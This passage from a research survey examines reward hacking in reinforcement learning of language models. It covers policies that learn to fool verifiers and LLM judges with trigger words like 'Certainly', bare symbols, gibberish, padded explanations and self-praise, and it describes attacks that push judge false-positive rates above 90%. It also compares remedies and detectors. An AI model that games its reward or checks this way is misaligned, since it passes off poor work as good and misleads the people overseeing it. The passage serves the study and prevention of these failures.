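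$$\hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the two variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy score is real. More noise makes that fraction smaller but never negative, so the gold score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude that a different kind of noise or error must explain their falling curves. They mainly attribute the fall to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

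An experiment with a gold model covers only some natural errors, however. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the proxy's mistakes come from limited data, limited size and imperfect training. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model, and the policy trained on it, can turn out wrong even with perfect labels. Its toy experiment had only eight prompts and eight possible responses, and a perfect annotator supplied two comparisons per prompt. But gold-model experiments leave out annotators' biases, such as the tendency of user ratings to favour agreeable answers. Gao and colleagues call this gap between labels and human intent the main limitation of their work.

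They also found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy, but not the gold score. A method that only slows the policy's movement away from its starting point can therefore look robust if the experimenter compares all methods after the same number of steps. Comparing peak gold scores, or gold scores at equal distance, avoids this mistake.

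### A training judge and a gold judge

More recent experiments apply the procedure with language models as judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged the answer to meet. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. Claude costs about 20 times as much per word, which is affordable for periodic checks but not for grading every training output.

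In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

A large gap between the two scores would prove little on its own, since one judge may be stricter than the other. Gupta and Joshi list a case in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. Yang and colleagues therefore look at the direction of the two curves and ignore the size of the gap. A fixed bias in one judge shifts its whole curve up or down by the same amount, so it can't make that curve fall while the other rises.

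The argument covers only biases that stay constant. Suppose the gold judge takes 10 points off any answer that runs to the length limit, whatever its quality. If such answers go from 10% to 100% of all answers, the gold score drops by 9 points even though the answers are as good as before. This could have happened here, because every answer late in the standard science run reached the length limit.

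Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves could also diverge because the gold judge's errors change with the policy, so they looked for other evidence. The judges disagreed almost entirely in one direction, with GPT-4o mini rejecting a criterion and Claude accepting it in at most 3.1% of cases. Answers from late in training also consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content. This second observation is more convincing because anyone can check it without trusting either judge.

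Their remedy drops a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, with the same selection for all answers to a prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Peak gold scores differed less, by 2.3 points on science and 0.3 on medicine, so the method would help much less if every run could be stopped at its peak. With one run per setting, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

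The remedy, dropping criteria at random, is itself a kind of random noise. On average it only rescales the advantages before GRPO normalises them, so its effect comes from the variation it adds. That variation is largest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion, which is typical of a shortcut. Yang and colleagues present this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism. If it is right, noise that would only slow learning under a correct reward can help under a flawed one, and a benchmark built on random flips would never show the benefit.

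### What can serve as the gold reward

A larger reward model is the easiest reference to use because it can score huge numbers of outputs, but it works badly if it shares the proxy's flaws. If both models overrate long answers, both scores rise as the answers get longer, and the experiment appears to succeed. Gao and colleagues warn that their synthetic setting might not transfer to the real world because the errors of different reward models are substantially correlated.

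Choosing a judge from another family, as in the rubric experiment, may not help much, because Kohli found that judges from different families share many errors.

Human judgement is closer to what the designer wants, but ordinary annotators are not experts. In Yan and colleagues' evaluation, human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time and a group of AI annotators about 64%. A policy can also learn to fool people. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Experts would catch more of these failures, but few projects could pay them to grade every saved version of a policy.

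A few tasks have an exact check, but it may not test what was intended. The proof checker Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five benchmarks of this kind that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. They also describe a logic benchmark whose checker tests only the predicted labels. Trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them, and one model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks.

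The gold judge may also become less reliable as training proceeds. Suppose a policy's accuracy stays at 50% but its mistakes become harder to spot, so the gold judge's false positive rate rises from 32% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues measured these rates for a weak and a strong model. If the judge accepts every right answer, the gold score rises from 66% to about 92% even though the policy has not improved. The proxy and gold scores would rise together, so the problem would not be visible in the curves.

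A policy could also learn a trick that happens to fool both judges. Gupta and Joshi report that GPT-4o, a popular gold judge, accepted 14.6% of short replies that contained no solution. Another attack searched a judge's output distribution for tokens the judge would accept, and raised false positive rates above 90% on 22 of 24 judge-dataset combinations. These tests used fixed or constructed outputs, so they show that a policy could fool a gold judge, but not how often policies trained against a different judge do so.

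Rewording a policy's outputs is a useful check that doesn't require a gold judge. If the policy has learned to produce good reasoning, it should keep most of its reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. Rewording the policy's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward, which means that much of what it had learned was wording.

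### Why accuracy on fixed outputs is a weak substitute

Picking the reward source that scores best on a fixed set of labelled outputs saves the compute needed to train a policy for every candidate, and sometimes it works. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, more accurate reward models produced better policies. Both studies compared reward models built in nearly the same way, which makes it more likely that a model with fewer errors also has fewer errors that a policy can exploit.

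Huang and colleagues show how the prediction can fail. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems from DeepScaleR. The training reward came from a rule-based checker, either alone or with a small language model that rechecked the answers the rules had rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training problems as the gold reward. On 1,000 examples, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

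Adding an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters to the rules raised the policy's best average score on six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model to be a better verifier. On fixed outputs that the rules had not accepted, the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%.

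The policy trained with it did worse, with a best score of only 55.6. After about 450 iterations, the training reward surged while the score from GPT-4o fell steeply, and training eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier often accepted. Because 55.6 is the best checkpoint's score, it understates the damage from continued training.

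Huang and colleagues looked for such flaws directly by testing verifiers with 13 kinds of trick answer on 471 problems. The table shows results for two of the trained verifiers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that are accepted.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Fooled by misleading openings | Fooled by added explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
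| General-Verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 22.1% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

General-Verifier is more accurate on fixed outputs, but xVerify is far harder to fool. Huang and colleagues suggest this is partly because xVerify gives its verdict directly, while General-Verifier writes out reasoning that a trick answer can steer. When they trained a policy with xVerify, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

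Trick answers test a verifier better than ordinary accuracy does, but they are not conclusive. The off-the-shelf verifier accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time and its fine-tuned version 29.5%, yet no policy hacked the off-the-shelf one. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. Luck may also play a part. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, training against one judge collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed, mostly because the policy started giving empty answers. A single run without hacking is therefore poor evidence that a verifier is safe. A reward model can also pass an adversarial test and still be hacked during training, as happened to one process reward model that had withstood attacks using its gradients.

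The same gain in verifier accuracy can also help a lot on one training set and little on another, even if no policy exploits the verifier. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with 13 language-model verifiers on 168 labelled cases, and also trained policies with both kinds of verifier. A strong model-based verifier mattered more when the answers were hard to check. DeepScaleR contains many plain numerical answers, so the choice of verifier makes less difference there.

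### SignCert-PO and reversed advantages

In principle, a training method could identify which of the reward model's scores are unreliable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on errors that reverse the sign of an output's advantage. Its method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each sign could change and reduces the influence of outputs whose signs are fragile.

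A typical reward model turns an output into a list of numbers, its features $h$, and multiplies them by a list of weights $w$ to get a score. The method builds on Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The advantage of output *j* is then

$$A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list. Changing the weights by a total distance of at most $\epsilon$ can change this advantage by at most $\epsilon\,\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$. The smallest change that could reverse its sign is therefore

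$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. For example, suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and two outputs both have features at a distance of 2 from the average. If the first has an advantage of 0.5, its $\Delta_j$ is 0.25 and the advantage shrinks to 0.3. If the second has an advantage of 0.1, its $\Delta_j$ is 0.05 and the advantage becomes −0.1, which reverses the update. The user chooses what share of each batch has a $\Delta_j$ below $\epsilon$, and the method sets $\epsilon$ to match.

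Ono and colleagues tested this with a gold model, as Gao and colleagues did. They trained a proxy on the gold model's labels for pairs of outputs, then used the gold model to judge the final policy. The gold model was Skywork-Reward, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The baselines were an ensemble of reward models, BSPO, which changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO, which trains against a pessimistic estimate of the reward. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's output to a human-written one.

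| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | Best rival | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% (AdvPO) | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% (BSPO) | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% (AdvPO) | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% (AdvPO) | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% (ensemble) | 48.6% |
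| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% (AdvPO) | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO came first in five of six settings, but won by a large margin in only two, summaries with Pythia 1B and instructions with Qwen2.5 1.5B. The other three wins are small compared with the variation between runs, or depend on a single run of a competing method. On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, SignCert-PO did no better than uncorrected Dr. GRPO. In both instruction settings, uncorrected training made the policy worse, which is reward hacking even by Laidlaw and colleagues' narrow definition.

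The experimenters also chose every method's settings by its gold win rate. This treats the methods alike, but it means the gold reward was not fully hidden. Someone without a gold model would have to choose the settings some other way and might not reach these scores.

Slower drift doesn't explain all of SignCert-PO's gain. On summaries with Pythia 1B, Dr. GRPO's gold score peaked and then fell, and even the peak was below SignCert-PO's final score. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's current outputs dropped towards 50% under Dr. GRPO but stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO. With a very weak KL penalty, however, both methods collapsed.

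These reversed advantages differ from the random sign flips in synthetic benchmarks, which are equally likely at any $\Delta$ and occur at a constant rate throughout training. In Ono and colleagues' experiments, the proxy and gold models disagreed more often about outputs with a small $\Delta$, and under Dr. GRPO the share of wrong signs grew during training. SignCert-PO depends on errors being more common at small $\Delta$. If random flips were the only errors, it would discard correct and wrong signals at the same rate. It would probably rank poorly on such a benchmark, but that ranking would be weak evidence of how it performs with a real reward model.

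SignCert-PO can also miss errors, because $\Delta$ measures how easily a change in the reward model's weights would reverse an advantage, not whether the advantage is correct. If the reward model strongly and consistently prefers a superficial feature, outputs with that feature can get a large advantage that no small change in the weights would reverse, and SignCert-PO would leave most of that advantage in place.

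### Training against every plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more cautious approach and train for the worst case. They use Laidlaw and colleagues' requirement that the true reward and the proxy correlate on the base policy's behaviour. The true reward could be any reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy, so they look for the policy whose lowest score across all such rewards is as high as possible.

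The worst case has a simple formula. Rescale both rewards so that, on the base policy's outputs, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any true reward in the set then equals $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Nothing is known about the remainder, so in the worst case it is low exactly where the new policy has gone. The guaranteed improvement over the base policy is

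$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{proxy}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{proxy}]^2}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy, and it grows quickly when the policy makes rare outputs common.

The keyword checker from the opening section, which has a correlation of 0.78 with the true reward, shows what this achieves. A policy that produces only accepted outputs, in their original proportions, incurs no penalty. Its guaranteed improvement is 0.75 standard deviations, which corresponds to its actual accuracy of 77%. A policy that writes only wrong answers with the keyword earns the same proxy reward, but its guarantee is −0.82, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0%. The formula separates these two policies, which the checker rates equally. But it guarantees a perfect policy only 0.28, less than the policy that is right 77% of the time, because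 it doesn't account for the perfect policy having moved in a good direction.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method, which penalises the same kind of drift but doesn't optimise for the worst case in the set. Four of the five tests were simulations of merging traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and watering tomatoes. In the fifth, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the gold score. Unlike in Gao and colleagues' design, the gold model didn't label the proxy's training data, so the proxy's errors could also come from differences in the data.

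The new method had much better worst-case scores than ORPO in the traffic, pandemic, insulin and language-model tests. Its design nearly guarantees this result, since it trains on the worst case and ORPO does not. On the reward used as the true one, the new method did better in the pandemic and insulin tests, but ORPO did better in the other three. The language model's gold score rose from 15.97 to 16.32 with the new method, 16.51 with ORPO and 16.12 with an ensemble of reward models.

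The comparison gave ORPO an advantage, because its penalty was tuned for the best true reward, which nobody can observe in practice. Liu and colleagues tuned their own method on the worst-case score. The results show that which method wins depends on whether the experimenter scores with one gold reward or the worst of many, but not which would win if neither were tuned with access to the true reward.

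The new method also needs a value for $r$, and a bad choice can greatly lower the worst-case score. In the traffic test, a policy trained with $r$ = 0.3 had a worst-case score of −22 when evaluated at a correlation of 0.9. A policy trained with $r$ = 0.9 scored about −9,330 in the same evaluation, even though it was trained for that correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value or estimating $r$ from a sample of outputs with known true rewards. For a language model, estimating $r$ this way requires a trusted scorer before training begins.

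## Injected errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A gold judge can share the flaws of the training judge. Random flips avoid that problem because the researcher knows every correct verdict, but they give the policy no pattern to exploit. Some testbeds provide both known correct scores and an exploitable pattern. The experimenter adds a systematic error to a trusted scorer's output, trains the policy on the faulty score and records the trusted score alongside it.

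### One arithmetic task, many faulty checkers

Egashira and colleagues used sums of three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They set the difficulty so that two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, started at roughly 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a correct checker. They trained the models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems with four outputs each, so the policy could not memorise a checker's mistake on a particular problem.

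Most runs had one type of injected error. With random errors, the checker rejected 20% or 50% of right answers, or accepted 20% or 50% of wrong ones. With format errors, it rejected right answers that contained a common code for opening a displayed formula, or right answers that lacked it. The near-miss checker accepted wrong answers within 10% or 100% of the true value. The keyword checker accepted any output that contained "Certainly" or, in other runs, "python".

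The table shows how often the trained policies were right on 500 new problems, with 16 answers per problem.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
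| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the formula code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without the formula code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts near misses within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts near misses within 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort these results into three outcomes. The true reward can lag behind clean training but end at a similar level (a delay), rise and then settle at a lower level (a plateau), or fall (a collapse). They count the random errors and the systematic false negatives as delays. That label is generous for OLMo, which was 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when half of the right answers were rejected. Nobody trained it longer to see whether it would catch up.

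Even a checker that rejected every right answer written in English only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. The correct checker tests only the number, so it accepts both kinds of answer, although a user who wanted a readable English answer would not.

The near-miss checker stalled training in a different way. By about step 50 its false positive rate was close to 100%, so nearly all outputs earned the same reward and the policy had little left to learn from.

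The outcome depended heavily on the keyword. The "Certainly" policies began their answers with the word and then worked through the problem. Given 16 tries, the Qwen version still solved 90.0% of problems, compared with 91.0% after clean training. The "python" version solved 4.0%. Outcomes were the same across three random seeds for clean training, near misses and both keywords. They were also mostly the same with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for half as many steps.

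### Conditional advantage

To explain the difference between the keywords, Egashira and colleagues measure whether a trigger tends to accompany right or wrong answers. The conditional advantage of a trigger *t* is

$$C(t) = \frac{A^*_1 + A^*_2 + \dots + A^*_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*_1$ to $A^*_n$ are the advantages these outputs would have under a correct checker.

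Suppose the policy writes four answers to a problem. Answers 1 and 2 are right, and answers 3 and 4 are wrong. The correct rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If "Certainly" appears in answers 1, 2 and 3, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = +0.33. If "python" appears only in answer 3, its conditional advantage is −1.

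Whether the checker accepts "Certainly" or "python", this group gets the rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0. The error rate and the update from this group are the same for both words. Over many groups, training makes the trigger more common, along with the style of answer that usually surrounds it. That style includes right answers for "Certainly" but not for "python".

Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation by training about 60 more OLMo policies, each with a different three-word trigger. They measured each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage in the untrained model's outputs. These four runs show the pattern:

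| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | Positive | 12.1% | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | Positive | 5.1% | 0.72 | To use the phrase in correct solutions |
| "let me verify" | Negative | 5.9% | 0.89 | To solve the problem without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | Negative | 12.8% | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt without answering |

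Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones did almost no harm. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare. The loss is therefore smallest for rare negative triggers and larger for both common negative triggers and positive ones. A single product can't capture this pattern, although Gupta and Joshi summarise the loss as following conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency.

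A keyword checker's rewards suggest why the trigger's frequency matters. The trigger's average benefit equals the error rate of outputs without it, which is 0.8 when those outputs are right 20% of the time but only 0.1 when they are right 90% of the time. If the policy learns arithmetic before the trigger spreads, the trigger adds little reward. A trigger that accompanies right answers doesn't have to spread before the policy learns arithmetic, because it becomes more common as the policy improves.

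Every phrase initially appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs, a range too narrow to show how rare a harmful trigger must be for the policy never to find it during training. The runs were also shorter than the main ones, with 300 planned steps, and 18 hit a time limit before that.

A simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) also shows that the starting point matters. The simulation varied the share of accepted outputs that were wrong before training. At 10%, accuracy rose along with the reward. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. The paper's analysis shows that the problem can reinforce itself, because wrong outputs contribute more to the next update when they make up a larger share of accepted outputs.

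### A stricter checker that did more harm

The near-miss checker accepts wrong answers both above and below the true value. Egashira and colleagues halved this region, keeping only the part above the true value or only the part below it. In the earlier example, a checker that keeps the upper part of the 10% region still accepts 1,100 but rejects 1,000.

The one-sided checker produced worse policies than the symmetric checker, especially with OLMo, and it could cause a collapse where the symmetric checker caused only a plateau. Yet it looks better in any audit of fixed outputs, because it accepts every right answer and never accepts a wrong answer that the symmetric checker rejects. Before training, it had a lower false positive rate and therefore a higher J.

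Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided region teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose a policy's guesses scatter by a few per cent around a target. With the symmetric region, the safest target is the true value, which is in the middle. With only the upper half of a 10% region, the safest target is 5% above the true value.

Any audit that counts mistakes on a fixed set of outputs will wrongly rank the one-sided checker above the symmetric one, because the symmetric checker makes all the same mistakes and more. This holds even if the audit weights some mistakes more heavily than others.

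### Predicting the outcome before training

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about audits in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. To explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request, their policy names the features of the request that mattered. Only 124,416 combinations of features are possible, so a verifier program can compute exactly which features each decision depends on and score every explanation. The researchers degraded this verifier in seven ways and trained models with about 4 billion parameters on the resulting scores.

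One degraded verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. A policy can satisfy this check by naming almost every feature, and the trained policy learned to do this. In one late output, it named eight features when three were enough. In the first run, the proxy reward ended at 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.87 on average.

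Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error on explanations of known quality. Selection error is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether the verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average, and used a short pilot run to see how often all outputs earned the same reward. Together, these measures indicated which kind of outcome would follow. Among verifiers with the same selection error, those that scored too high did more damage.

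The size of the damage was much less predictable. The verifier that ignored padding lowered true reward by 0.218 in the original set-up but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten repetitions with different software, models and settings. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap, but none accounted for it.

Selection error also adds less than it seems to when verdicts are simply pass or fail. Take one right and one wrong output, and let $e_-$ and $e_+$ be the false positive and false negative rates. The verifier prefers the wrong output with probability $e_-e_+$ and ties with probability $e_-(1-e_+)+(1-e_-)e_+$. Adding half of the ties gives

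$$\text{selection error} = \frac{e_- + e_+}{2} = \frac{1-J}{2}$$

For such verifiers, selection error contains the same information as J, so by that measure the one-sided checker would look safer than the symmetric one. The audit can do better when rewards are graded, as they were here. But it caught the padding because the researchers had included padded explanations among their test cases, and it could have missed the flaw without them.

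Random errors also lowered the true reward in this testbed. In two runs, the verifier misread each of ten features with 15% probability, so about 80% of explanations had at least one feature misread. The true reward ended at 0.68 and 0.65, about as low as with padding.

### The same flaw with a different policy

The effect of a planted error also depends on the model. When Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, the "python" trigger had no effect because the policy never wrote the word. The near-miss checker had caused plateaus in the base models, but it made this model collapse at nearly every threshold they tried. They suspect that the model could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding near misses taught it nothing useful.

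Some patterned errors are hard to exploit. When the checker accepted any output whose length fell in a certain range, the false positive rate usually stayed below 30%, and the errors only delayed training. Wide ranges did more harm, as did ranges near 300 tokens, the length that outputs approach in clean training anyway.

The harm also depends on how reliably the trigger works. If it works only 80% of the time, a wrong answer that contains it earns 0.8 on average, while a right answer still earns 1, so the policy with the highest reward is again an accurate one. When "python" worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen policy began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither policy exploited the word. A real judge that rewards a trick only some of the time may therefore do much less harm than a planted rule that always works, even if an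 audit finds the same trick in both.

### Adding correct verdicts during training

Many teams could afford to use an expensive, accurate verifier for part of training. Egashira and colleagues tested this approach by alternating the faulty verifier with the correct one.

For errors that normally cause a plateau, using the correct checker once every 10 steps was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. In a 500-step run, that means 12,800 correct verdicts instead of 128,000. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, only a little more slowly. Preventing the collapse required using the correct checker every 2 steps, or for half of all verdicts.

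In most cases, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. Once every output contains the trigger, the faulty checker rewards all outputs equally and no longer affects the updates, so the policy learns only from the steps that the correct checker scores. Accuracy recovers, but the faulty checker's false positive rate rises to 100%, and anyone who later removes the correct checker is left with a policy that always triggers the flaw.

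Moya and colleagues use correct verdicts more selectively. They trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the correct last two digits, so copying the hint earned full reward. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO. The verifier accepted 99.4% of the resulting policy's outputs, although only 2.2% were correct.

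Their remedy audits a random share of the accepted outputs to find which are wrong. It then adjusts each update to make those errors less likely while changing the growth of the acceptance rate as little as possible. If total acceptance grows as before and accepted errors become less frequent, correct answers must make up the difference. Accuracy reached 97.2% when every accepted output was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were.

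These figures don't show that selective audits are better than alternation. A policy can write "Certainly" and still solve the sum, but it can't copy a wrong hint and give a right answer, so any remedy that restored accuracy in the digit task had to remove the trick. Moya and colleagues' correction also started from a model that already gave many right answers. Their theory does show that some correct verdicts are necessary, because the training record looks the same whether the accepted outputs are right or wrong. No method using only that record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers.

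### CHERRL: a planted bias in a language-model judge

Arithmetic has an exact answer, but many real rewards come from judges that grade open-ended text. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed for this case, called CHERRL. A language model first grades each answer against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, and this grade serves as the clean reward. A second judge looks for one planted feature. If the feature is present, the answer earns a bonus:

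$$\text{training reward} = \text{clean reward} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main runs. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (medical questions). On each dataset they planted four biases in separate runs: certain words, a fixed structure, warm closing phrases and self-praise.

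The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were warm phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed structure on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover in time.

They date the start of hacking to the step when the bias becomes common both in the average reward and among top-scoring answers. The gap between training reward and clean reward is 0.5 times the share of answers that earn the bonus. The start date therefore shows when the bias spread rather than when quality fell, which they measured separately on benchmarks.

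To explain the different onsets, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{g}{1-g} \div \frac{h}{1-h}$$

Here $g$ is the share of good answers (those with a clean reward above 0.5) that show the bias, and $h$ is the share of poor answers that do. Suppose self-praise appears in 20 of 100 good answers and 30 of 100 poor ones. The odds are 20/80 = 0.25 for good answers and 30/70 ≈ 0.43 for poor ones, so the ratio is about 0.58. Like a negative conditional advantage, a ratio below 1 means the bias tends to accompany poor answers.

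The last column of the table gives IFBench scores for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench scores for the medical runs. IFBench is an instruction-following benchmark. The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench.

| Dataset and planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, no bias | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
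| VerInstruct, fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, no bias | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench, warm phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

On both datasets, self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. It would have looked like the safest of the three biases in a test that stopped after 400 steps. On HealthBench, the policies trained with the other two biases still finished slightly above the untrained model, so they lost some of the benefit of training but did not hack the reward under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

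Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy finds a bias sooner when the bias tends to accompany good answers. The three onsets within each dataset fit this rule, but a comparison across datasets does not. When they repeated two of the settings with a bonus of 1.0, the fixed structure on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than certain words on HealthBench (0.95 against 0.87), yet the policy found it later, at step 262 compared with step 70. The order also contradicted the rule with a bonus of 0.3. The odds ratio doesn't capture how common a bias is at the start, which mattered in the arithmetic experiments and may explain some of these onsets too.

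### Finding a bias and amplifying it

CHERRL separates how long a policy takes to find a bias from how fast the bias then spreads. The bias spread rapidly after onset in five of the six hacked runs, with the fixed structure on VerInstruct as the exception.

Wang and colleagues think this structure was hard for the policy to produce. When they asked the untrained model for each feature directly, it produced the fixed structure in only 66% of attempts, compared with 95% for self-praise, 98.7% for warm phrases and all 300 attempts for certain words.

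A larger error in the reward can help a policy discover a flaw without helping it exploit the flaw faster. On HealthBench, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for certain words from step 133 to step 70. But on VerInstruct, the share of answers with the fixed structure took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at every bonus size.

Known onsets also let researchers test methods that look for hacking in training logs. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares answers from different stages of training without seeing the clean reward. Its better version's estimates of the six onsets were off by 20 steps on average, whereas two simpler monitors that examined each stage separately did not detect three of the six. They did not run any of these detectors on the two settings without hacking, so the false alarm rates are unknown.

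### How closely planted errors resemble natural ones

Planted triggers reproduce a failure that also occurs with real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a judge that tended to accept stock openings to a solution. Eventually, 94.26% of its outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of answer checkers, reports an error that is "maximally systematic" by Egashira and colleagues' definition and does not show up in an overall error rate.

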